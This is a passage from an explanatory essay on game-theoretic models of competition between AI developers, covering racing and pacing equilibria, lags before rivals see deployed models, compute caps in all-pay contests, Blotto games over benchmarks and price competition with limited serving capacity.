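In an example with a hazard of 0.9, between the two limits, A is at the safety threshold and B is 0.1 behind. If both race from now on, A's future is worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. A could instead pace until B catches up. If both then pace, A's future is worth 0.370. If B keeps racing and A has to resume racing, it is worth 0.340, less than if A had raced throughout, because A has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Whether A should slow down therefore depends on what it expects B to do after catching up.

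Both equilibria recover from small deviations, unlike the middle one in the example of the escalating spending rules. In the racing equilibrium, a developer that pauses briefly does best to start racing again. In the pacing equilibrium, if both developers slightly overshoot the threshold, they wait for safety to catch up, and if one gets slightly ahead, it waits for its rival.

Large disturbances still end the pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold stops waiting once its lead exceeds about 0.29, at which point it earns around 2.4 times as much as its rival. Two developers who are level with each other stop waiting if they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they cover in only 0.12 units of time at full speed. An agreement to pace could therefore come too late even if every developer expected the others to keep it.

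Under the same formulas, a compute cap might eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose a cap lowers the top speed from 1 to 0.75 while safety still advances at 0.5. Racing is then only 0.25 faster than pacing, down from 0.5, so both limits halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 is now above the upper limit, so the racing plans are no longer an equilibrium. If the cap also slowed safety progress by 0.25, the limits would stay at 0.5 and 1.

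The limits also depend on the shape of the hazard. With a constant hazard, they fall towards zero as safety progress approaches the developers' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that this doesn't happen if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The racing equilibrium can then persist even when safety progresses almost as fast as the developers, because the developers stay close to the threshold, where the hazard is small, for a long time.

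### When plans do not determine what happens

In a race divided into months, the developers' choices this month determine where they start next month, or the odds of each starting point if chance is involved. But in continuous time, a pair of plans may not determine the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each developer races except when its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, at which point it advances at speed g.

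Suppose both developers start at 0, the threshold starts at 1 and g is 0.5. They reach the threshold at time 2, when it is at 2. They could then follow it forever at speed 0.5, which fits their plans because their capability always equals the threshold. They could also go straight through it at full speed. This fits their plans too, because they are at the threshold for only an instant, when their speed adds nothing to their capability, and they plan to race whenever they are above it. At time 3 they are at 2.5 and safe if they followed the threshold, or at 3 and in danger if they went through it. They could also follow the threshold for a while and leave it at any later moment.

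Fudenberg and Koh repair this in two steps. They first define which paths a pair of plans allows. At each state, the developers may use any combination of speeds that the plans prescribe there or arbitrarily close by, as well as averages of these. At the threshold in the example, each may therefore choose any speed between 0.5 and 1. A theorem on differential equations by Aleksei Filippov then guarantees at least one path from every starting point.

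The second step assigns each developer the payoff from whichever path allowed by the plans is best for that developer. The two developers' best paths could differ, so an equilibrium outcome must be a single path that gives both their best payoff. The racing and pacing equilibria each have such a path from every starting point. Fudenberg and Koh test for deviations by checking every path that could follow when one developer changes its plan, and none gives that developer a higher payoff.

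With this repair, the model has an equilibrium at every level of hazard. The result depends on the convention that developers expect the best path. If they feared the worst path instead, they might value the same plans differently. This calls for care with the mathematics, but it gives little reason to doubt that the two equilibria exist, because the arithmetic behind the limits of 0.5 and 1 compares growth rates and risks and doesn't depend on what happens in a single instant.

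### Threats and hidden capabilities

Markov plans exclude some threats that developers might make, such as a plan to pace as long as everyone has always paced and to race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when Markov plans do, which is when pacing together is at least as good as racing together. But plans that depend on history add other equilibria. For example, if the hazard and the discount rate are low enough, two developers can take turns at risky development and both do better than by pacing.

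All this assumes that each developer sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, the most capable models are often internal and unseen by outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Profits and risks come only from deployed models, and rivals can observe only those models. A developer that secretly starts racing can build a lead for the length of the lag before its rival responds.

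With the numbers used above, their formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still a Nash equilibrium.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing (units of time) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is moderate. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small secret lead is worth having. At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer wouldn't want to race even if its rival never found out. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, since a developer level with a racing rival can't reduce the risk by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. This would make pacing possible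 at more levels of hazard, but developers might still race.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies a race that two developers can leave but not rejoin. Each advances at full speed until it stops, and then keeps earning profits from what it has built. Only pushing the frontier forward is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped. If each developer immediately sees when the other stops, a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists under the paper's assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh construct it by letting one developer choose the best moment to stop first, given how the other will respond.

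This isn't the only equilibrium, but in every equilibrium the frontier lies between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the first point at which a developer tied with its rival would stop if the rival's capability stayed frozen. Suppose A and B reach it together. If A stops, B faces a frozen rival and stops too, so A can end the race alone. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B's capability stays where it is, and even then continuing isn't worth the risk, so neither goes further. The floor is the point where a developer would stop if its rival had never left zero. No equilibrium frontier is below it, because a more advanced rival only strengthens the incentive to continue.

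In one of their examples, a developer's market grows at rate 0.3 with its own capability, and a logit rule like Gan's determines its share of that market. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at rate 0.4. Their formulas give these bounds.

| Contest steepness | Frontier when the race ends | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | Between 1.9 and 3.5 | Between 44% and 78% |
| 2 | Between 1.6 and 4.7 | Between 36% and 94% |

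With no contest for market share, there is only one possible frontier. A steeper contest raises the ceiling and makes the prediction much less precise. It can also lead the developers to stop at different points. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, both developers stop at the ceiling when the steepness is 1. When it is 2, both stop below the ceiling, one earlier than the other. Because the developers are identical, there is a second equilibrium with their roles reversed.

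The ceiling depends on two assumptions that fit AI development rather badly. One is that stopping is permanent. A developer that has halted a training run can usually start another, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds if developers can resume. Threats to resume could keep a race going past the ceiling or make developers stop earlier.

The other assumption is that the danger ends when development stops. If the technology stays dangerous after everyone stops, a developer faces the existing risk whether it continues or not, so only the growth of the risk deters it. In that case, raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of capability makes the race longer. Developers who already face a high risk have less to lose, like the firms in the Chicago model that expect to end up worse off even if they win.

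### Slow detection and low trust

A developer that stops first takes a risk if its rival doesn't notice immediately, because the rival keeps taking its customers and adding to the danger until it does. *Racing to Ruin* models this with a random delay before the rival finds out. In the main example, with time measured in years, a developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. Racing brings disaster after one year on average, and the discount rate is 10%. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a year's current profits to each developer, while stopping together is worth 10 times.

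Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 years. With a shorter delay, developers stop in finite time in every equilibrium. Even a delay of almost 15 years is short enough because stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a small chance of being noticed before a disaster justifies stopping first. Some waste remains because each developer would like the other to stop first and may hold out for a while. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

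Distrust can do more damage. Suppose each developer might be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does, and the average delay is two years. If each developer puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, developers race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational developers may still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls as trust rises. It is 4.4% when each developer sees a 50% chance that its rival is rational.

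Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is low. If a developer thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational, and detection takes three years on average, stopping immediately is one of the equilibria. Below about 2.3 years, racing is the only equilibrium, because each developer would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below about seven months, a developer gains by stopping first if it thinks a rational rival would otherwise keep racing, and a race to disaster is no longer certain.

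The percentages depend on invented profits and risks, so the direction of the effect is more useful. It means that better monitoring doesn't always help. If developers strongly distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could remove the equilibrium in which they stop.

### What several equilibria predict

A model with several equilibria predicts a set of outcomes, and the developers' beliefs about each other determine which one occurs. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, moving from racing to pacing takes less trust when the developers are closer together. If A leads by 0.1, it should let B catch up if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that B will then pace. With a lead of 0.2, that chance must be at least 48%, and with a lead above 0.29, A shouldn't let B catch up even if it is certain that B will pace.

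A public promise can therefore matter even if nobody can enforce it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, rivals can respond to each other, and when the hazard is between the two limits, a developer that expects the others to pace does best to pace too. A promise can change those expectations without changing anyone's profits or risks. It wouldn't last in Gan's model, where rivals can't respond.

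Some equilibrium outcomes are worse than others, but there is a limit to how bad they can be. Any developer can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, which guarantees it a minimum payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. A path with too much early risk would give the developers less than this minimum, so it can't be an equilibrium outcome. Fudenberg and Koh use this minimum to derive an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date, provided that safety progress is fast enough and the discount rate is high enough.

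Having several equilibria also makes it harder to infer developers' beliefs about the danger from their actions. In the example with constant hazard, the racing plans are an equilibrium at any hazard up to 1. So two developers that race might think the danger is negligible, or they might both prefer pacing but each expect the other to refuse. Permanent pacing would be more informative, because they would do it only if they perceived a hazard of at least 0.5.

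## The case against a stable spending level: small leads that win almost everything

In Gan's model, doubling the contest steepness pushed every developer to the upper limit on research, but the race still had an equilibrium. In other models, no fixed level of spending is stable when the contest is steep. A developer that is slightly behind gains by spending enough to move slightly ahead, and its rival then gains by doing the same. Eventually the next increase costs more than it is worth, so one developer gives up and the other no longer needs to spend as much. Mixed strategies usually restore an equilibrium, but in one kind of contest with unequal budgets, no equilibrium exists even with mixed strategies.

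### When returns diminish fast enough

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers who compete on leaderboards where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, and wants to win as large a share of these comparisons as it can. With two developers and one capability, developer *i*'s payoff is

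*σ(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)) − c(xᵢ)*,

where *x* is investment, *f* converts investment into capability and *c* is its cost. The function σ converts the gap in capability into a chance of winning. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the developers are level.

Raman and colleagues prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if the cost of an extra unit of investment never falls and

*σ″(z)/σ′(z) ≤ −f″(x)/f′(x)²*

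for every gap *z* and every investment *x*. The right-hand side measures how quickly returns to investment diminish. The left-hand side measures how quickly an extra bit of capability becomes more valuable as the gap changes. It is positive for a developer that is behind, because each step towards the rival raises the chance of winning by more than the step before. Such a developer's payoff can have two peaks, one where it gives up and one where it overtakes. If returns diminish fast enough, this can't happen.

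In the proof, the inequality makes each developer's payoff concave in its own investment, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the last. Winning every comparison is worth only 1, so no developer would spend more than 1, and the useful choices form a closed, bounded range. The Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem then guarantees a pure equilibrium. The general version, for any number of developers and capabilities, imposes the same condition on each capability.

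A particular case makes the inequality easier to read. Suppose σ is logistic, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, so that each unit of extra capability multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, e^τ, where τ is the steepness. Suppose also that capability is *a* log(1 + *x*), a form that Raman and colleagues use in an example. The odds that developer *i* beats developer *j* are then

*((1 + xᵢ)/(1 + xⱼ))^(aτ)*,

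and the inequality reduces to *aτ* ≤ 1. In other words, doubling 1 + *x* must not more than double the odds of winning. Steepness therefore depends on the production of capability as well as on the judges. A demanding leaderboard has the same effect as a technology that turns compute into capability unusually well.

If *a* and τ are both 1 and investment costs 0.1 per unit, each developer invests 1.5 in equilibrium and nets 0.35, compared with 0.29 if it invested nothing. This equilibrium is also stable. If one developer raises its investment to 2, the other's best response is 1.48, and the first's best response to that is 1.50.

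The condition is stricter than it needs to be. When *aτ* is 2, there is still an equilibrium in which both developers invest 4. Above about 2.3, that equilibrium disappears because each developer would rather invest nothing than match its rival. Raman and colleagues don't test the inequality, though a later section covers their leaderboard data on rivals catching up.

### Leapfrogging

In an appendix, Raman and colleagues give an example that can lack a pure equilibrium. Capability equals investment, so returns don't diminish. Investment has no cap, and each unit costs α. The chance of winning is logistic with steepness τ, so an extra unit of investment raises it at a rate of at most τ/4, which is reached when the developers are level. If τ is at most 4α, extra investment is never worth its cost and both developers spend nothing. If τ is above 4α, no pure equilibrium exists.

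Suppose the steepness is 8 and the unit cost is 1. Two developers that spend the same amount can't be in equilibrium, because either could spend slightly more and gain twice what the increase costs. Nor can a developer in equilibrium spend something but less than its rival. While it is behind, each extra unit of spending returns more than the last, so it would do better by either spending more or spending nothing. That leaves only the case where one developer spends something and the other spends nothing.

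If the rival spends 0, the leader does best to spend 0.220, which wins 85% of comparisons and nets 0.633. The rival earns 0.146 by staying at 0, but it would earn 0.413 by jumping to 0.441, which would put it as far ahead as it was behind. The rival does better by jumping at every steepness above 4α, because its gain from jumping is exactly twice what the leader gained by taking the lead (here 0.266 and 0.133).

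If A and B take turns choosing their best responses, starting with A at 0.220 and B at 0, their choices repeat in a cycle.

| Move | Payoff from the move | Payoff from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| B jumps from 0 to 0.441 | 0.413 | 0.146 (staying at 0) |
| A jumps from 0.220 to 0.661 | 0.193 | 0.029 (dropping to 0) |
| B drops from 0.441 to 0 | 0.005 | −0.028 (jumping to 0.881) |
| A cuts from 0.661 to 0.220 | 0.633 | 0.334 (staying at 0.661) |

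After the fourth move they are back where they started. The exact cycle depends on them taking turns and each expecting the other to stay put, but there is no pure equilibrium even without those assumptions.

The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, by Glicksberg's theorem. Raman and colleagues focus on pure strategies because these describe definite investment plans. The mixed equilibrium gives a probability distribution over spending levels.

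Constant returns are a strong assumption for AI, where developers usually must multiply their compute for each further step in capability. But the logarithmic example shows that diminishing returns don't guarantee an equilibrium, because a steep enough contest can outweigh them.

### What a common cap does

Raman and colleagues don't study compute caps, but one can add a cap to their example. Suppose neither developer can spend more than *m*. With steepness 8 and unit cost 1, two developers that both spend the cap each net 0.5 − *m*. Neither can go higher, and because the payoff of a developer that is behind curves upwards, the only reduction worth checking is to drop all the way to zero. So both spending the cap is an equilibrium if

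*0.5 − m ≥ 1/(1 + e^(8m))*,

which holds for caps up to about 0.479. At a cap of 0.4, for instance, each nets 0.10 and would get 0.04 by dropping out. No other pure equilibrium exists at these caps. A tighter cap makes both developers better off, since each still wins half the time but spends less.

At a cap of 0.49, a developer nets 0.010 by matching its rival and 0.019 by dropping out. One developer therefore drops out, the other cuts its spending to 0.220, and the first re-enters. No pure equilibrium exists at this cap or any higher one, though a mixed one does. In the largest-integer game, any common cap produced an equilibrium because players could name a large number without spending anything. When spending is costly, a pure equilibrium requires a cap low enough that both developers want to spend up to it.

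### When any lead wins everything

Raman and colleagues note that their choice to measure success by win rate in comparisons, rather than by rank, affects whether an equilibrium exists. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a producer that gets a fixed reward for having the top model on a leaderboard it cares about and nothing for any other place. The payoff therefore jumps as soon as one model overtakes another for first place.

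The extreme case is an all-pay contest, in which the highest spender wins and no one gets back what they spent. The previous example approaches this case as the steepness grows without bound. Economists have used all-pay contests to study lobbying, patents and elections, and the standard treatment is *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996). *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) gives the development of large language models as one of its examples.

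Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10 to each, and compute costs 1 per unit. Without a cap on spending, in equilibrium each spends a random amount, with every level from 0 to 10 equally likely. A developer that spends 6 wins 60% of the time, so it breaks even on average, as it would at any other level in that range. Each spends 5 on average, so their combined spending averages 10, the full value of the prize.

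Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, work out what happens when both contestants face the same cap and have an equal chance of winning a tie. If the cap is below half the prize, both spend the cap. With a cap of 4, each nets 1, and spending any less would lose for certain. (At steepness 8, the corresponding limit was 0.479 of the prize, just short of one half.)

If the cap is between half the prize and the full prize, the developers randomise their spending. With a cap of 7, each spends exactly 7 with probability 0.6, and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 4 at random. A developer that spends 7 beats its rival 40% of the time and ties 60%, so it wins with probability 0.7 and breaks even on average. Spending any amount *x* up to 4 wins with probability *x*/10, which also breaks even. Spending between 4 and 7 wins no more often than spending 4, so neither developer does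 it. Average spending is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5, the same as without a cap, but high spending is much more common because a developer that would have spent between 4 and 10 now spends exactly 7.

This example contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that equal budgets above half the prize can leave no equilibrium. Their list of possible strategies for equal budgets omits any with a gap in the middle, like the one between 4 and 7 here. Che and Gale's result is the one to rely on, because one can check directly that neither developer gains by departing from their strategies.

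Caps can even raise total spending when the developers value the prize differently. Suppose the prize is worth 20 to developer A and 10 to developer B. Without a cap, B stays out half the time, A wins 75% of the time, and they spend 7.5 in total on average. With a cap of 4.5, A can no longer outspend B, so both spend the cap, for a total of 9, and each wins half the time. Che and Gale suggest that a limit on each firm's research spending could likewise raise the total and bring an innovation sooner. A regulator who caps compute to slow a race would want to rule this out first.

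With more than two developers, a cap also affects how many take part. If the prize is worth 10 to each developer and the cap is 3, three developers can each spend 3 and gain a third of a unit on average, but a fourth would lose half a unit on average. The formulas don't determine which three take part, so again there are several equilibria.

### Unequal budgets

Developers rarely have the same compute budget. Suppose A can spend up to 7, B can spend up to 4, the prize is worth 10 to each, and a tie gives each an equal chance of winning. Making the budgets unequal in this way leaves the contest with no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

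Suppose an equilibrium existed. A can win for certain by spending slightly more than 4, which nets almost 6. A's equilibrium payoff must therefore be at least 6, since otherwise A would switch. Every amount above 4 nets less than 6, so A never spends more than 4. B can then at least tie by spending 4, which is worth at least 5 − 4 = 1, so B's equilibrium payoff must be at least 1.

Because both payoffs are positive, each developer must have a real chance of winning even when it spends its lowest amount. Their lowest amounts must be equal, since a developer with a lower one would always lose when spending it. Both must also spend exactly that amount some of the time, because otherwise one of them would have almost no chance of winning near it. But if that amount is below 4, either can gain by spending slightly more and winning the ties. The lowest amount must therefore be 4, so both always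 spend 4 and A's payoff is 1. This contradicts the first step, where A's payoff had to be at least 6.

No equilibrium exists because A wants to spend the smallest amount above 4, and there is no such amount. Raising B's cap restores the mixed equilibrium described above only if the cap reaches 7, the same as A's. If B's cap is at least 5 but below 7, B's payoff may be zero instead of positive. A then has to spend exactly B's cap fairly often to stop B from matching it. B responds by avoiding amounts close to its cap, so A could save money by spending slightly less.

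The same problem appears in the literature on budget-constrained contests. Liu and colleagues give the example of a player with a budget of zero and a richer one who values the prize at 1. If ties are settled by a coin toss, the richer player wants to spend the smallest amount above zero, but no such amount exists, so there is no equilibrium. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, prove that an equilibrium exists for a broad class of contests with caps, but they have to assume that a player whose cap might bind can spend any amount up to the cap but not the cap itself. B would then have to spend less than 4, and A could be certain of winning by spending exactly 4.

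Szech's *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (2015) describes work by Sergiu Hart as analyzing unequal caps with ties split equally, which may look like a counterexample. The published version of that work, *Allocation Games with Caps* (Hart 2016), reports solving all-pay contests with unequal caps. Szech adds that unequal caps have an effect similar to that of a common cap with ties going to the less restricted player. The proof above shows that with equal splitting the two can be similar but not identical, because A can get as close as it likes to the payoff it would have if it won ties, but can't reach it.

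### Repairing the failure

The simplest fix is to let the richer developer win a tie at its rival's cap, as Liu and colleagues do. In equilibrium, A spends exactly 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends a random amount between 0 and 4. B stays out with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends a random amount in the same range. A nets 6 on average at every amount it uses. B breaks even on average, including at 4, where it wins only in the 40% of cases when A spends less.

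Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, proved that this kind of repair works quite generally. If a game's payoffs jump only because it is unclear how players should share a prize at certain points, at least one sharing rule gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies. That rule may have to divide the prize differently at different points. In the example, the only part of the rule that matters is who wins when both spend 4.

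*The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games*, by Dasgupta and Maskin (1986), keeps the sharing rule fixed and gives conditions under which a mixed equilibrium exists despite jumps in payoffs. One condition requires, roughly, that a player who ties could do at least as well by spending slightly more or slightly less. This fails for B when both spend 4. B nets 1 by tying, would lose almost 4 by spending slightly less, and can't spend more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it also fails for two developers with a common cap, who still have an equilibrium.

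Another way to restore an equilibrium is to count compute in whole units. This makes the game finite, so Nash's theorem applies even if ties are split. In one equilibrium, A spends 1 or 3 with probability 0.2 each and 5 with probability 0.6, while B spends 0 with probability 0.6 and 2 or 4 with probability 0.2 each. They never tie, and on average A nets 5 and B breaks even. This fits a result in *All-pay auctions with asymmetric effort constraints*, which covers discrete spending and any number of players. If one player has a higher limit than all the others, only that player has a positive expected payoff, however much the others value winning.

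A forecaster can also keep continuous amounts and equal splitting and accept an approximate equilibrium. If A spends 4.001 in the 60% of cases where it previously spent 4, and nothing else changes, B can't gain by changing its plan and A can gain at most 0.0006. Amounts even closer to 4 make this possible gain as small as desired. The largest-integer game allowed no such approximation.

The different repairs lead to almost the same prediction.

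| Version of the contest | A's average spending | B's average spending | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins ties | 3.2 | 0.8 | 92% |
| Whole units, ties split | 3.8 | 1.2 | 88% |
| Units of 0.01, ties split | 3.21 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Approximate equilibrium, ties split | 3.20 | 0.80 | 92% |

The missing equilibrium therefore matters little for a forecast. It is an artefact of combining perfectly divisible spending with an equal split at one exact point. Pastine and Pastine similarly note that a rule allowing a donor to spend at most $10,000 is the same as one requiring it to spend less than $10,000.01, so it makes no practical difference which one a model uses. Like money, chips and hours of use come in units, although these are small relative to a frontier developer's budget.

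The failure also depends on B's limit being absolute. Suppose B can rent compute beyond 4 units at a price of 3 per unit. B would break even by spending on 6 units if that guaranteed a win, so A can secure a payoff of 4 by going just above 6. An exact equilibrium now exists with ties split equally. A chooses a random amount up to 6, with 40% of the probability spread evenly below 4 and 60% spread evenly above it. B stays out 40% of the time and otherwise picks a random amount up to 6. Neither developer has a positive probability of choosing any particular positive amount, so ties no longer matter. Che and Gale's 2006 reply, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, discusses a related finding by Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein that a cap on lobbying has no effect if exceeding it raises costs gradually.

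### What remains when ties don't matter

The tie rule can matter a great deal even when an equilibrium exists under every version of it. With the common cap of 4, if ties are split equally, both developers spend 4 and each wins half the time. If A always wins ties, perhaps because customers stay with their current provider unless another is clearly better, the equilibrium is the one in the first row of the table. Average total spending drops from 8 to 4, and B wins only 8% of the time. Szech shows that without a binding cap the tie rule usually makes no difference, because the contestants almost never spend the same amount. A cap makes ties likely because it gives both contestants a reason to stop at the same amount.

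The direction of the effect depends on which developer the rule favours. Suppose again that the prize is worth 20 to A and 10 to B. With ties split equally, the cap that maximises total spending is 5, and the developers spend 10 in total. If B always wins ties, Szech finds that a cap of 10 raises the average total to 12.5. Total spending is highest, at 13.3, when the rule favours B only slightly, giving it two thirds of the ties, and the cap is about 6.7. An advantage at the cap makes the weaker developer willing to spend more, and the stronger one has to keep up.

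A slight difference in budgets has the same effect as a rule that favours one side. In the all-pay contest with equal valuations, raising A's cap from 4 to 4.01 while B's stays at 4 turns an even race into one that A wins about 92% of the time. Pastine and Pastine point out that a common legal limit rarely gives contestants exactly the same maximum score, because some turn spending into results better than others. Two AI developers with the same compute cap but slightly different algorithms would also reach different maximum capabilities. The equilibrium in which both spend the cap and share the prize therefore requires their maximum capabilities to be exactly equal, which a regulator could hardly arrange.

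This sensitivity comes from the assumption that any lead wins everything, so making the contest less steep reduces it. With steepness 8, a unit cost of 1 and a cap of 0.4 for B, both developers still spend their caps as long as A's cap is no more than about 0.435, which is 9% above B's. If A's cap is higher than that, B would rather drop out, and no pure equilibrium exists. A mixed equilibrium exists whatever the two caps are, because payoffs are continuous and don't depend on a tie rule.

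The lack of a stable spending level is therefore the more robust failure. It appears in Raman and colleagues' example at any steepness above 4α, even though small differences in spending there change the chance of winning only slightly. Treating near-equal models as tied would not necessarily fix it. *All-Pay Auctions with Ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson, 2016) analyses a contest in which a player must lead by more than a set margin to win, and both get the same fraction of the prize if neither does. Equilibria exist for every margin and every value of a tie, but the players typically randomise over several separate ranges of spending. A developer in such a contest must choose between spending enough to win and spending just enough to avoid losing, and its rival can't tell in advance which it will choose.

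## The case against a stable allocation: many benchmarks and limited serving capacity

A developer that uses all its chips must still decide what to use them for. If each developer's total compute is fixed, rivals can't keep outspending each other as in the last section, but there may still be no stable way to divide it among uses. A developer that competes on several benchmarks can gain by moving compute to wherever its rival is weakest. When developers sell access to similar models from limited serving capacity, there may be no stable price either, which makes it hard to say how much a chip earns by serving customers.

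### Three benchmarks and six units

Suppose developers A and B each have 6 units of compute for tuning a new model, and customers compare the models on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. The developer that puts more units on a benchmark wins it. A developer that wins at least two benchmarks wins the contest, and any other result is a draw. Leftover compute has no value, so both developers use all 6 units. This is a Colonel Blotto game, named after a fictional officer who divides his troops among battlefields. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed it in 1921.

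If A puts 2 of its 6 units on each of the three benchmarks, B wins with (3, 3, 0). That allocation loses to (0, 4, 2), which loses to (2, 1, 3). A developer can beat any known allocation by putting one more unit than its rival on each of the rival's two weakest benchmarks. This takes at most 6 units, because the rival has at least 2 units on its strongest benchmark and so at most 4 on the other two. In any pair of definite allocations, at least one developer isn't winning and could win by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

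The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer randomly assigns 4 units to one benchmark, 2 to another and none to the third. The table shows how each possible division of units does against this strategy across all six possible orders.

| Division | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
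| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

No division wins more often than it loses, so neither developer can gain by departing from the random order.

The result is similar if compute is perfectly divisible. *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* (Weinstein, 2012) describes equilibrium strategies in which the amount allocated to each benchmark, taken alone, is equally likely to be anything from zero to two thirds of the budget, here 0 to 4 units. Against such a strategy, each unit adds at most a quarter to the expected number of benchmarks won, so a developer with 6 units wins at most 1.5 benchmarks on average. With equal budgets, no developer can lead on all three, so each wins one or two, and an average of 1.5 means winning the contest half the time.

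### Unequal training budgets

Suppose A still has 6 units but B has fewer. The table gives A's equilibrium advantage, which is its wins minus its losses per 100 contests.

| B's budget | Is there a pure equilibrium? | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 0 |
| 5 | No | 29 |
| 4 | No | 67 |
| 3 or less | Yes | 100 |

With 4 units, B can avoid losing to any allocation it can predict, so A still has to randomise. One of A's best strategies is to put 3, 2 and 1 units on the benchmarks in random order, which wins two thirds of the time and never loses. With 3 units or fewer, B can't match A on two benchmarks if A puts 2 units on every benchmark, so A always wins with that fixed allocation.

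Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, finds the same pattern in the version where a player's payoff is the number of fields it wins minus the number it loses. When players allocate whole units, a mixed equilibrium always exists, and a large enough lead gives the stronger player a fixed allocation that beats any allocation the weaker player can choose. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, solved this version for equal budgets, but some cases with unequal budgets remain open.

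A weaker developer may also give up on some benchmarks. Brian Roberson solved the game for divisible resources and unequal budgets in 2006, treating each field (here, a benchmark) as a separate prize. If the budgets are 6 and 5 and there are three benchmarks, the stronger player puts between 0 and 4 units on each, with every amount equally likely. The weaker player abandons each benchmark with probability one sixth and otherwise chooses an amount in the same way, and it wins about 42% of the benchmarks on average. According to Roberson's *Errata* (2010), this kind of equilibrium applies to three fields when the weaker budget is more than two thirds of the stronger one. A weaker developer that specialises might therefore be randomising, but it might equally have customers who care about only one skill.

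### How far benchmarks resemble battlefields

The instability depends on one extra unit being enough to win a whole benchmark. In the lottery version of the game, a developer that puts *x* on a benchmark against its rival's *y* wins it with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) cites earlier proofs that this version has pure equilibria. If two developers each have 6 units to spread over three benchmarks and want to maximize their expected number of wins, the equilibrium is for both to put 2 on each. If one developer switched to (3, 3, 0), its expected number of wins would fall from 1.5 to 1.2.

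Training also differs from sending troops to separate battlefields because a larger pre-training run usually improves results in mathematics, coding and science together. The Blotto game fits only the compute that a developer uses to improve a narrow skill, for example by post-training on programming problems. Even there, a developer seldom knows its rival's allocation before release, so it can't respond as easily as B did above. I expect the game to be more useful for understanding which skills developers emphasise than how much compute they use for training.

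### Two providers with no stable price

Once a model is ready, the developer has to sell access to it. Joseph Bertrand argued in the nineteenth century that two firms selling the same product would undercut each other until the price fell to cost. Francis Edgeworth later pointed out that this needn't happen if neither firm can serve the whole market. Economists call price competition between firms with limited capacity Bertrand-Edgeworth competition.

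Suppose two providers offer equally good models. At price *p*, customers want 1 − *p* units of inference in total, and serving them has no running cost. Each provider has capacity *k*. Customers go to the cheaper provider until it is full, and those who value the service most are served first, which economists call efficient rationing. The more expensive provider, charging *p*, can then sell at most 1 − *k* − *p* units.

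Suppose each provider has a capacity of 0.5. If both charge the same positive price, both have spare capacity, and either can gain many customers by charging slightly less. If both charge zero, they earn nothing, and one would do better by charging 0.25 to the customers its rival cannot serve, selling 0.25 units and earning 0.0625. If the prices differ and the lower price is below 0.5, the cheaper provider is at full capacity and could earn more by raising its price slightly. If the lower price is 0.5 or above, the more expensive provider sells nothing and would do better by undercutting its rival. So no pair of definite prices is an equilibrium.

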